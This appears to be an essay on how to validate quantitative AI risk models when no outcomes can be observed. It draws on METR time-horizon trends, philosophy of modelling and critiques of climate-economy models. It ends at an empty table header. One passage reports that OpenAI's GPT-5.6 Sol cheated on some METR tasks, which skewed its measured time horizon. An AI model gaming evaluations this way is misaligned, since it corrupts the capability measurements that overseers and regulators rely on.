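# Validating quantitative models of AI risk without ground truth

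## What validation means when the outcome cannot be observed

A quantitative model of AI risk is a set of equations, usually written as a computer program, that turns assumptions about artificial intelligence into numbers, such as the chance that criminals use an AI system to shut down a power grid, the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks, or the date at which AI systems can do most AI research themselves. Regulators have begun to ask for such models. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced systems to model the large-scale risks they create using "state of the art" methods, but does not specify which methods qualify. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no consensus on this question.

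Most fields that rely on risk models can check them against observed outcomes, which are called ground truth. An insurer, for example, compares a flood model with flood records and corrects the model if the two disagree. Models of AI risk mostly lack ground truth because most of the harms they describe have never happened. Whether anyone should rely on these models, and for what, therefore depends on other kinds of tests and on a clear idea of what a test can establish.

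### A growth model in one line

A very small model is enough to introduce the vocabulary. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assigns each system a time horizon: the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the system completes half the time. The longest horizon among leading systems has grown by repeated doubling, which suggests this equation:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

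The equation has two inputs, today's longest horizon (H₀) and the number of days ahead (t). Its parameter, D, is the number of days the horizon takes to double, and its output, H(t), is the horizon on the future date. If today's horizon is ten hours and D is 131 days, the equation gives 69 hours a year from now.

Modellers fit D by adjusting it until the curve passes as close as possible to the horizons METR has already measured. Earth scientists call this calibration, but forecasters use that word for the match between the probabilities they state and how often the events occur. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a D of 196.5 days for all the data since 2019 and 130.8 days for the data since 2023.

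Verification is checking that the code does what the model's description says. Here that takes a minute. If t is set to twice D, the output must be four times H₀. If it is 1.4 times H₀, someone has inverted the fraction. Validation is judging whether the model represents its subject well enough for a stated use. Code that passes verification can still fail validation, because if horizons stop doubling, the program will follow the model's description and give the wrong number.

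METR's uncertainty range for the faster doubling time is 107 to 161 days. Ten hours become 48 in a year if the doubling time is 161 days, and 106 if it is 107 days. Uncertainty about the right value of D is called parameter uncertainty. Modelers usually handle it with Monte Carlo simulation: they draw D at random from its range, run the equation, repeat this a few thousand times and report the spread of outputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI speeding up AI research, does this with METR's range, expressed as a yearly growth rate between 1.57 and 2.36, and with ranges for five other inputs. The choice of data matters as much as the range. With the doubling time for the whole period since 2019, ten hours become only 36, which is below the whole spread.

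Structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the equation itself or the causes it includes, is harder to put into a simulation. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and finds it about as well supported as endless doubling. The fitted curve is steepest on 6 June 2025. A curve of that form levels off at twice its height at the steepest point, so on this account horizons were already halfway to their ceiling on that date. More random draws of D would not have revealed that possibility. New data can eventually help show which curve is right. When METR's longest measurement reached 12 hours, the newsletter writer foxphilip wrote in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the point, though noisy, seemed to invalidate a recent argument against exponential growth.

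Models of harm need to be more complex than this. A probabilistic risk model breaks a harmful event into steps, assigns each a probability, and combines these with the size of the loss. A system-dynamics model tracks quantities that build up or decline over time, and the feedback through which their levels affect how fast they change. An agent-based model simulates individual actors, such as firms or states, and derives the overall result from their interactions. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a system's score on a capability test is an input to all of these models, and that the output should be the likelihood and amount of harm.

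### Why the ground truth is missing

The simplest reason an outcome cannot be observed is that it has not happened. *Dark Speculation* (2025) sorts catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those already on record. Only the last kind provides data. Jackson and colleagues add that near misses, which could have been used instead, are poorly documented. They also note that nobody can show a model to be valid without outcomes to compare it with, yet the model is meant to help prevent those outcomes.

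For some risks, historical data can partly make up for the missing outcome. For cyberattacks, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the historical frequency of attacks made without AI, then estimates how much AI improves the attackers' performance, which is called uplift. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline. VoxEU's *When risk models hallucinate* warns about estimating without relevant data in finance. It uses "hallucination" for what happens when analysts force a model to estimate the likelihood of extremes that its data do not contain.

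Many of these events may also be unrepeatable, and a single outcome is very weak evidence about a probability. Suppose one modeller puts the chance of a particular catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% under the first estimate and 60% under the second, so observing such a decade favours the lower estimate by odds of only three to two. A catastrophe in the third year would favour the higher estimate but would hardly refute the lower one, since 1% events do happen. Flood modellers avoid this problem by pooling data from many rivers and years, but AI risk modellers cannot pool many histories of advanced AI.

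A published warning can also change the outcome it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a stylised epidemic in which officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A forecast of 90% leads to distancing and no outbreak, while a forecast of 30% leads to no distancing and an outbreak, so any probability the forecaster publishes turns out wrong.

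A correct public forecast can exist even when the forecast affects the outcome, as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued in 1954. They were replying to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who had concluded in 1928 that this kind of effect made accurate public forecasts of the economy generally impossible. The condition, given in *Performative Prediction* (2023), is that the outcome must vary continuously with the forecast. The epidemic example doesn't meet it, because policy changes abruptly at a forecast of one half. If officials tightened measures gradually, so that the chance of an outbreak was one minus the forecast, a forecast of one half would be correct, but an even chance of an outbreak would be little comfort. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes more generally that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions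 of this sort, though they may not be desirable ones.

Boeken and colleagues recommend forecasts that are conditional on the action taken, such as an outbreak without distancing and no outbreak with it. Both forecasts can be correct whatever officials choose, but only the one for the chosen action can be checked. If a conditional forecast of AI catastrophe persuades governments to act, no one can observe what would have happened had they done nothing, or tell from the outcome whether the warning was sound or a false alarm.

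Lastly, the technology changes before data accumulate. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind its original time-horizon figures mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR has to keep building harder ones as AI improves. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the later suite take a person 16 hours or more. Jackson and colleagues note that as attackers adopt AI in ways outsiders cannot see, it also becomes harder to learn how often attacks succeed without AI, which is the baseline for measuring uplift. Researchers may have to run experiments with volunteers to find out.

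### What agreement with data can show

Even in a field rich in observations, researchers cannot prove their models true. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) make the classic case for this in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. They wrote about models of groundwater and rock chemistry, at a time when American agencies wanted such models to support a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. By "verify" they mean establishing truth, which is much stronger than checking code. They hold that this is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where the description leaves out nothing that could affect the result. Their example of an open system is a woman who says that if it rains tomorrow she will stay home and revise her paper. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete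 rather than false, and no list of exceptions drawn up beforehand would have been sure to include her mother's death.

Suppose a researcher stays home to revise a paper whenever it rains. A visitor who finds her at home revising cannot conclude that it is raining, because she may have stayed in on a fine day. Inferring that a model is true because it agrees with the data is the same mistake. Disagreement is more informative, since it shows that something is wrong, but a large model contains so many side assumptions that it may be impossible to find the faulty one.

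Different models can also fit the same data equally well. The doubling curve and the S-shaped curve give the same output over much of METR's record, so the choice between them rests on simplicity, taste or politics. Errors within a model can also cancel. A cyber-risk model that assumes three times too many attackers and a third of their true success rate will still reproduce last year's damage. Its estimates will be wrong once AI changes one of those numbers but not the other.

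The data also depend on assumptions. In June 2026 METR could not give a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Less obvious choices, such as the statistical model, also affect the estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) applies a different statistical model to METR's public results and obtains different horizons, with better predictions of success overall.

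Modellers often defend a model by fitting it to half the data and testing it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues argue that the test usually goes badly and the modellers then adjust the parameters again, which makes the second half part of the fitting. They also cite a review of five studies in which hydrologists returned years later to models that had passed such checks. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, typically because the modellers had misunderstood the system from the start or had not foreseen a change in conditions.

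A model can still be confirmed by degrees, and confirmation grows with the number and variety of tests it passes. Oreskes and colleagues think models are mainly useful as heuristics, for exploring what-if questions and seeing which measurements to make next. Their argument that models can only be confirmed by degrees is sound, but, as they acknowledge, it applies to every empirical claim, so it cannot by itself separate a good model from a poor one. AI risk models have a more specific problem, which is that even partial confirmation needs observations. There are no observations of the catastrophe, the model's final output, so only parts of the model can be partially confirmed.

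### Adequacy for a purpose

In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) proposes testing the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. She thinks that even "confirming the model" is the wrong aim, because modellers simplify on purpose and so already know that parts of their model are false. And if a good match with data counts in favour of the model in general, people will trust its other results without reason. Winsberg and Harvard, in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, compare models to subway maps. Distorting distances is no fault in a subway map, but drawing two separate stations as one dot would be a serious one, because passengers would try to change trains there.

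Parker distinguishes adequacy in a single instance, where using the model achieves the purpose on that occasion, from adequacy for a type of use, where it is very likely to do so each time. A lucky forecast is enough for adequacy in a single instance, but a regulator who plans to consult a model every year needs it to be reliable. Both kinds of adequacy depend on the target, the user, the method and the circumstances as well as the goal, so an accurate model may still be inadequate because its users cannot understand it or because it takes too long to run.

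Whether the one-line growth model is adequate depends heavily on its purpose. For predicting whether time horizons will be longer next year, the exact doubling time D hardly matters, and even the S-shaped curve gives the same answer. For predicting when horizons will grow from ten hours to a working month of 167 hours, the shorter doubling time gives about 530 days and the longer one about 800, while on the S-shaped curve horizons may never get that long.

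Modellers can sometimes find out whether a model is adequate by trying it on a sample of its intended uses, but not when that means waiting for a disaster. Parker gives the example of a model of how radioactive material would spread from a breached reactor. Modellers can test it indirectly, on the spread of other materials in other places, but success in flat places is weak support if the reactor stands among hills. Her longest example is a model that Haasnoot and colleagues built to rank water policies for the Rhine delta up to the end of this century. They compared one component with past lake levels and asked experts whether simulated changes to the dikes had believable effects. After the model passed a series of such checks, they declared it fit for purpose. Parker observes that they never explained why those checks, taken together, were sufficient.

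An obvious objection to validating a model for a particular purpose is that the modeller can always pick an easy one. Parker comes close to recommending this. If it is unclear whether a model is adequate for one purpose, she suggests looking for a related, "easier-to-achieve purpose that is also of interest", such as showing that something is possible instead of predicting that it will happen. On the account of possibility she is discussing, an outcome counts as a real possibility, roughly, if there is no good reason to think it could not be the case. This standard is easy to meet for AI risk, because the less people know about a subject, the fewer such reasons they have.

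Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this problem in 1994. One hydrologist had proposed that modellers should change a performance criterion their model could not meet to something more plausible but still acceptable. Oreskes and colleagues asked, "Who decides what is plausible and what is acceptable?" The analysts at Yucca Mountain had defined an adequate model as one good enough to show compliance with federal regulations, which left open whether the regulations were adequate.

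Parker's view answers part of this. A model is judged adequate only for a particular purpose, so showing that a catastrophe is possible gives no reason to trust the model's estimate of its probability. The view also allows models to be rejected for some purposes. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but kept them for other variables. The easier purpose must also be "of interest", presumably to the people who will use the result. Winsberg and Harvard hold that the user's intentions determine what a model is for. If an official needs to know whether a risk is below some limit, the modeller cannot settle the matter by answering a different question.

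That answer works only while the model's builder and user are in contact. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that when different people generate and use data, adequacy for purpose can stop being a good evaluation tool. Wallis is writing about models of data, but the concern also applies to models of AI risk. A research group may publish a model to compare defences, and a ministry may use it a year later to decide whether a system is safe to release. Nothing in the definition of adequacy prevents this, so someone has to write down the purpose before testing starts and justify the model again for each new use.

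Jackson and colleagues point out that many current AI risk models cover only a few of the ways harm could occur, so their totals may be closer to a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can be good enough for finding the dominant routes to harm or comparing defences, but officials cannot use the same figure as evidence that the risk is small.

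## What critics of climate-economy models found

Climate economists faced the same difficulty more than thirty years ago. Governments wanted a price for the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide, but most of that harm lies decades or centuries ahead. To estimate this price, called the social cost of carbon, economists built integrated assessment models, which combine a simple climate model with a model of the economy. Critics have since examined these models almost equation by equation, and most of their objections apply to any model that estimates harm nobody has yet observed.

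### From emissions to a price

The best-known integrated assessment model is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the current version, DICE-2023. It starts with the economy. Capital, labour and productivity determine world output, and output determines emissions of carbon dioxide:

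E = (σY + E_land) × (1 − μ)

Y is output and σ is the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of output, which at first falls by 1.5% a year. E_land is emissions from land use, and μ is the share of emissions that climate policy prevents, about 5% in 2020.

DICE uses four notional reservoirs to track the carbon dioxide that stays in the air. The reservoirs drain at different speeds, and they drain more slowly as total emissions rise, because land and oceans absorb a shrinking share. Each doubling of carbon dioxide in the air traps an extra 3.93 watts per square metre, which eventually warms the planet by 3.0°C. Two delay terms spread that warming over time.

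Warming then reduces output, according to the damage function:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

T is the warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius, and Ω is the share of world output lost. Three degrees of warming reduces output by 0.003467 × 9, or 3.1%. Because the function is quadratic, each further degree reduces output by more than the one before, and six degrees reduces it by 12.5%. Of the 3.1%, 1.6 points come from a survey of published studies, 1.0 from a study of climate tipping points, and 0.5 from Barrage and Nordhaus's own allowance for harms the studies omit.

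To price a tonne of carbon dioxide, the modeller in effect reruns the whole chain with one extra tonne emitted in 2020. Every later year is then very slightly warmer, and people consume slightly less. The social cost of carbon is the sum of those losses, each converted into today's money. If present policies continue, DICE-2023 projects 3.6°C of warming by 2100 and a social cost of $66 per tonne.

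### How much a distant loss counts

Converting future losses into today's money requires a discount rate, r, which economists usually build up like this:

r = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, is the rate at which people's welfare counts for less merely because they live later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the consumption if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

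*Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2013) compares two well-known choices of δ and η. Nicholas Stern, who led a 2007 review of climate economics for the British government, argued on ethical grounds for a δ near zero and set η at 1. In 2008, Nordhaus chose a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2 in an attempt to match market returns. If consumption grows by 1.4% a year, Stern's values give a discount rate of 1.4% and Nordhaus's give 4.3%.

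Suppose warming will cause $1 million of damage in 100 years. At a discount rate of 1.4%, the present value of that damage is $1 million divided by 1.014¹⁰⁰, or about $249,000. At 4.3%, it is about $15,000. The two economists could agree completely about the climate and still differ by a factor of 17 on how much to spend today to prevent the damage.

The usual argument for market rates is that $15,000 invested at 4.3% would grow to $1 million in a century, so anyone who spends more than that on prevention leaves the future poorer than it could have been. This holds only if somebody makes the investment and passes the money on. The opposing argument is that market rates show how people trade off their own money over years or decades, not what they owe to people not yet born. Pindyck, an economist at MIT, thinks economists have little to say about that obligation. He treats δ as a choice for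 policymakers, which could be positive, zero or even negative.

In DICE-2023, the social cost of carbon depends heavily on the discount rate. It is $32 per tonne at a constant rate of 5%, $87 at 3%, and $485 at 1%.

### Pindyck's charges

Pindyck (2013) concluded that integrated assessment models tell policymakers "very little." He does not doubt that emissions are costly, but he objects that modellers can get almost any figure they like. Nordhaus's 2008 analysis implied a social cost of carbon of around $20 or less, and Stern's implied more than $200. Swapping their inputs would have given Nordhaus a much higher figure and Stern a low one. A modeller who already favours strict or lax policy can choose a discount rate to match, and the model makes the opinion look like a finding. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) adds that the US government's working group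 settled on a 3% discount rate because its members could all accept it, without ever claiming that it was correct.

Economists' disagreement about the discount rate is well known, but the damage function is easier to mistake for science. According to Pindyck, no economic theory determines its shape, and there are no data on what happens to an economy in the decades after the world warms by 5°C. Modellers pick a convenient curve and set its coefficients so that two to four degrees of warming reduces output by a few per cent, in line with common opinion. For example, Nordhaus supported his 2008 damage estimates with a statement by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that 4°C of warming could reduce world output by 1–5%. Pindyck found that the panel had taken that range from its own survey of integrated assessment models.

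Pindyck also doubts that models should subtract climate damage from the level of output. He cites a study by Dell, Jones and Olken of 136 countries over 50 years, which found that higher temperatures reduce the growth rate instead. The difference matters because lost growth compounds. If warming cuts yearly growth from 2% to 1.9%, the economy is 9% smaller after a century than it would have been, and the gap is still widening.

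In his view, policy should depend on the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a very large fall in human welfare at whatever temperature it occurs. A curve fitted to small losses at modest warming gives no information about that chance. Nordhaus partly agrees. In an earlier version of the DICE-2023 paper, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) put a "warning label" on the damage function for large temperature increases, because they had fitted it to warming of 1 to 4°C. The function still gives a loss of 12.5% at 6°C, and the output doesn't mark that figure as less reliable than the one for 3°C.

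Pindyck's last criticism is that developers have oversold integrated assessment models. He recalls the "Limits to Growth" models of the 1970s, which predicted economic collapse as the world ran out of oil and metals. Those models left out how rising prices cut consumption and encourage substitutes, yet people trusted them, partly because they ran on a computer. Pindyck does not put integrated assessment models on the same level, but he thinks they have been oversold in a similar way. This criticism concerns how people present and use models, so it could apply even to a good one.

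### Why random draws do not repair an unknown equation

Pindyck objects to using Monte Carlo simulations to account for this uncertainty, arguing that nobody knows the right distributions to draw from. In earlier work, he gave three plausible distributions for future warming the same mean and variance, but they implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid the warming.

His deeper objection is that nobody knows the equation either. Suppose damage rises with the cube of warming instead of the square, and both curves give 3.1% at three degrees. At six degrees, the squared curve gives 12.5% and the cubed curve gives 25%. If a simulation draws the squared curve's coefficient from within 50% of its central value, the results at six degrees range from 6% to 19%. More draws would never produce 25%, because every draw uses the squared curve.

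The modeller could include both curves, and several others, but the answer would then depend on the weight given to each, and there are no observations at six degrees of warming to base the weights on. Pindyck concludes that one learns nothing by attaching arbitrary distributions to an arbitrary function. That goes a little too far, because such runs can show which assumptions move the result most, which is the aim of global sensitivity methods, and sometimes they show that a decision stays the same under every proposed curve. But the spread of the output reflects only the uncertainty the modeller put in, so it doesn't show how wrong the model could be.

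### Fat tails and missing harms

Even the physical half of the chain has an awkward kind of uncertainty. The warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide depends on feedbacks, such as melting ice that exposes darker ground, which absorbs more heat. Pindyck uses a simple formula from the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker:

λ = λ₀ / (1 − f)

Here λ is the eventual warming, λ₀ is what it would be without feedbacks, and f is the strength of the feedbacks, between 0 and 1. If λ₀ is 1.2°C and f is 0.6, the warming is 3°C. If f is 0.4, the warming is 2°C, but if f is 0.8, it is 6°C. Symmetric uncertainty about f therefore produces skewed uncertainty about warming, with a long upper tail.

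Economists call a tail fat if its probabilities shrink more slowly than exponentially. As Pindyck reports, Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that uncertainty about parameters can produce a fat tail for warming, which makes catastrophe relatively likely and cutting emissions very valuable. For example, if a loss twice as large is always half as likely, every size of loss adds the same amount to the expected loss, and the total keeps growing as the modeller includes larger disasters. People usually run DICE once with central values, which leaves out the tail.

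Pindyck accepts that the distribution of climate outcomes may have a fat tail, but argues that this alone need not make cutting emissions very valuable. Losses cannot exceed everything people have, so the expected loss is finite. The value of cutting emissions then depends on how bad the worst case is and how much people would give up to avoid it, and a climate model can't provide either.

Stern argued in 2013 that the damage functions leave out many possible impacts, some of them catastrophic. In a 2021 paper, he and Joseph Stiglitz argued that integrated assessment models also leave out how losses fall on rich and poor, and market failures other than unpriced emissions. DICE treats the world as one economy with one good, so a dollar lost in a poor country counts the same as a dollar lost in a rich one. Stern and Stiglitz would start from an agreed limit on warming and work out the carbon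 price needed to stay within it. When Barrage and Nordhaus ran a case like this, holding warming below 2°C required a carbon price of $200 per tonne by 2050, compared with $115 on the path that best balances costs and benefits in their model. Starting from a limit removes the need for a damage function to set the price, but somebody still has to justify the limit.

### The defence

Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute that specialises in environmental economics, called Pindyck's critique "much ado about nothing." It replied that modellers simplify openly and draw on detailed studies of particular sectors, which Pindyck himself endorses. The government had also published results for several discount rates, so readers could see the effect of the choice. The institute conceded that the models make little more than "a token bow" to catastrophes, but said this was no problem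 so long as users understood it. That condition is hard to meet, because the people who use a model's results in cost-benefit analyses rarely built the model.

The institute made a stronger point when it noted that Pindyck's conclusions are milder than his abstract. He compares climate policy to insurance. He also mentions, with apparent sympathy, the case for taxing carbon at the government's figure, which was $21 or $33 per tonne at the time, and adjusting the tax as knowledge improves.

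Pindyck's 2015 article appeared in a symposium with papers by John Weyant and by Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, whom he names as likely to find his verdict too harsh. He also presents the arguments for using the models. One is that all models simplify, and another is that the links between climate and the economy are too complex to follow without a model. The hardest for him to answer is that experts who offer an opinion already have some model in their heads, so it is better to write that model down.

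Pindyck replies with a much smaller model. Experts might say that without new climate policy there is a 20% chance of losing 10% of world output in 50 years, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing half. The expected loss is 7.5% of output. An analyst calculates the present value of avoiding that loss and divides it by the tonnes of emissions to be cut, which gives a social cost of carbon. Anyone can follow the calculation, but it doesn't remove the old disagreements. A loss in 50 years is still worth four times as much today at a discount rate of 1.4% as at 4.3%, and the probabilities are opinions with no track record. Pindyck expects experts to agree on these numbers more easily than on the details of a large model, though he gives little evidence that they would.

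Barrage and Nordhaus defend DICE as suited to its purpose, much as Parker would. They write that a simple model can show the trade-off between present and future consumption more clearly than a detailed one, and that a model is not meant to replicate the world. They also report that their estimate is close to those from other recent models when all use the same discount rate.

Pindyck had noticed this in 2015 and drawn the opposite lesson. If the discount rate nearly settles the answer, he wrote, the model is "almost a distraction." Both sides make too much of the agreement. Models that draw on the same studies can agree and all be wrong, and the choice of equations does affect the result. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* (2025) compares a damage function by Nordhaus with one by Howard and Sterner. The second makes the social cost of carbon slightly more than three times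 as high in every case. Across all the discount rates, damage functions and warming paths compared, the social cost of carbon ranges from $26 to $1,800 per tonne.

### What better evidence changed

In 2017 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the government's method at its request. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), the Academies recommended a different modelling framework, further research on each step and a new approach to discounting. In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022), Rennert, Errickson and colleagues built a model called GIVE (Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator) to carry out the near-term recommendations.

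GIVE replaces the single damage curve with separate estimates for deaths caused by temperature, farming, energy use in buildings and sea-level rise. Its projections of population, growth and emissions combine statistical models with the judgement of experts. Rennert and colleagues ran it 10,000 times and obtained a mean of $185 per tonne, with a range of $44 to $413 between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The official US figure at the time was $51. They also show what happens to the mean as they turn an older version of DICE into GIVE one step at a time:

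| Model | Social cost of carbon, per tonne |
|---|---|
| DICE-2016 | $44 |
| GIVE's climate model and projections, DICE's damage function, 3% discount rate | $59 |
| The same with GIVE's own damage functions | $80 |
| The same with a 2% discount rate | $185 |

Roughly three quarters of the increase comes from the last step, lowering the discount rate to 2%. Rennert and colleagues justify that rate by the long fall in real interest rates and a survey of economists. These are serious reasons, but they don't settle the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus about what the rate should match. The range of $44 to $413 applies only at 2%, and at 1.5% the mean is $308.

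GIVE is much less open to the criticism that damage functions have no foundation. A panel of health experts produced its mortality estimates by reviewing published research on temperature and deaths, and its farming estimates rest on a similar review of crop yields. In a modest test of structural uncertainty, Rennert and colleagues also substituted two global damage functions from other reviews, which changed the mean social cost of carbon by no more than 18%.

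The improvement in modelling catastrophe is small. The farming estimates cover only one, two and three degrees of warming, and the only tipping point in the model is a rapid collapse of Antarctic ice. The model omits conflict, migration and the loss of species. Rennert and colleagues therefore think their figure is probably too low.

### What happened to the number

US agencies had used the social cost of carbon in more than 60 major regulations by 2022, according to Rennert and colleagues. The estimate changed with the administration. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2019, under President Trump, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used $1 to $8 per tonne. The EPA used models and assumptions similar to those of the previous administration, but counted only damage inside the United States and applied discount rates of 3% and 7%. In 2023, under President Biden, the agency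 used newer evidence, counted worldwide damage, applied rates of 1.5% to 2.5%, and estimated $140 to $380 for a tonne emitted in 2030.

The second Trump administration abandoned the figure. A White House memorandum by Clark (2025), *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, ended the policy of keeping a uniform federal estimate. Where court rulings oblige agencies to quantify emissions, it tells them not to put a dollar value on the harm, because the uncertainties are "too great." Its list of uncertainties includes three that Pindyck had raised (the discount rate, future growth and the economic effects of warming) and adds whether human emissions are changing the climate at all.

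In February 2026 the EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It put the savings at more than $1.3 trillion in *What They Are Saying* (2026). The agency left the cost of the extra emissions out of its analysis, arguing that the warming caused by this one repeal would be small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Resources for the Future objects in *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) that many small changes add up, and that analysts should include the effect and state the uncertainty. The EPA repealed the standards for power plants in September. In November Resources for the Future estimated that the climate and air-quality benefits lost through the two repeals were worth more than five times the savings. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, has sued over both repeals, according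 to its staff members Hankins, Doniger and Levin in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet* (2026).

When an agency leaves a cost out of a cost-benefit total, it counts that cost as zero. Neither Pindyck nor Nordhaus would accept zero, and Pindyck wrote that almost all economists agree that burning carbon costs society more than it costs the person burning it. He criticized the models to argue for a better way to judge the risk, while the memorandum cited similar doubts as a reason to remove the risk from the calculation.

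### Questions for any model

Users of any such model can start by asking which inputs are value judgements, since some are hard to spot. GIVE's estimate of deaths rests on medical evidence, but converting deaths into dollars requires a price for a life. Rennert and colleagues use about $10 million for an American in 2020 and adjust it in proportion to national income, so a death in a country with a tenth of American income per person counts for about $1 million. Deaths account for nearly half of the $185 total, so a reader who rejects that adjustment has to reject the total, however good the medical evidence is. Anyone who models AI-assisted attacks faces the same choice about how to value lives if the model combines deaths and financial losses in one figure.

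Another question is which equations have evidence behind them, and over what range. In DICE, physics supports the link from carbon dioxide to warming far better than economics supports the link from warming to lost output. A single uncertainty range around the final figure hides that difference. The same question applies to GATE, an integrated assessment model of AI automation.

Finally, users need to know what a model omits and whether each omission raises or lowers the estimate. Filling most of the known gaps in climate models would raise the estimated cost of carbon, so Rennert and colleagues can call their estimate conservative. In a model of AI risk, omitted responses by defenders may offset omitted routes to harm, so the estimate is not necessarily a lower bound.

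## Growth and timeline models of AI

GATE resembles DICE, but models computing power instead of carbon dioxide. Investment buys computing power, which automates work and raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment. *GATE* (2025) describes the model, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, released in March 2025 with a website where anyone can change the settings.

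### From investment to output in GATE

The first of GATE's three modules turns money into effective compute, which is the amount of calculation available multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If new chips allow four times as many calculations, and better algorithms need only a third as many for the same result, effective compute rises twelvefold. The simulated economy can buy chips, factories and data centres, or pay for research that improves hardware and software, but expanding quickly costs extra.

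The second module models how effective compute automates work. The compute used to train AI systems determines what share of the economy's tasks they can do, and the compute used to run them determines how much of that work they do.

The third module calculates the economy's output from the work of people and AI systems, machinery, buildings and, if the user chooses, a resource in fixed supply, such as land. Higher output leaves more to invest, which restarts the loop.

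The model assumes that a single planner makes all investment decisions to maximise the present value of what people consume. The discount rate, which Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about, therefore matters here too, because a planner who cares less about later years builds fewer data centres. In the basic version, the planner also knows in advance how AI will develop. Users can add uncertainty about how much compute automation needs, and Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to slow investment.

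The first module has the most data behind it because past chip prices and algorithmic efficiency can be measured. However, Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and leaves out the supply of training data. The third module is a standard growth model, but economists have only been able to compare such models with economies in which people do most of the work.

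The link from compute to automated tasks is mostly assumed, and it plays the same role as the damage function in DICE. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), GATE estimates the compute needed for human-level AI from comparisons with the human brain, then assumes a gap between the compute that automates 20% of tasks and the compute that automates all of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a millionfold gap takes six years to close and a ten-billionfold gap takes ten. Data from an economy that has automated less than 20% of its tasks cannot show how large the gap is.

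Assumptions about displaced workers can matter just as much. GATE offers two extremes, in which displaced workers either all move to other tasks or never work again. Suppose AI takes over 90% of tasks, and the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. If the displaced workers all move to the remaining 10%, ten times as many people do those tasks, and output can rise tenfold. If they all stop working, the remaining tasks have no more workers than before, and output cannot rise.

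GATE leaves out shortages of training data, which probably makes its projected growth too fast, and all productivity gains unrelated to AI, which makes it too slow. Epoch AI presents the model as a first step and a way to explore scenarios. A guessed automation rule is acceptable for that purpose, because users can change it and see what happens, but it is a weak basis for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings put that arrival in 2034, but a different comparison with the brain would give a different year.

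### A curve that reaches infinity

Unlike GATE, timeline models estimate only when AI systems will first be able to do a particular thing. The best-documented one accompanied *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about how superhuman AI might arrive and what would follow. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their medians were somewhat later.

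The timeline model behind the story forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The model's simpler method extended the trend in METR's time horizons. It used the length of task a system completes 80% of the time, which is shorter than METR's usual 50% horizon, and started from 15 minutes in early 2025. The forecasters then chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need and worked out when the trend would reach it.

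They gave 45% of the weight to a curve that grows faster than an exponential, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.5 × 0.9, or 4.05 months, the third 4.5 × 0.9², and so on. Adding up the first n doublings gives:

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero. The total therefore approaches 45 months but never exceeds it, however many doublings it includes.

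| Doublings | Time horizon | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
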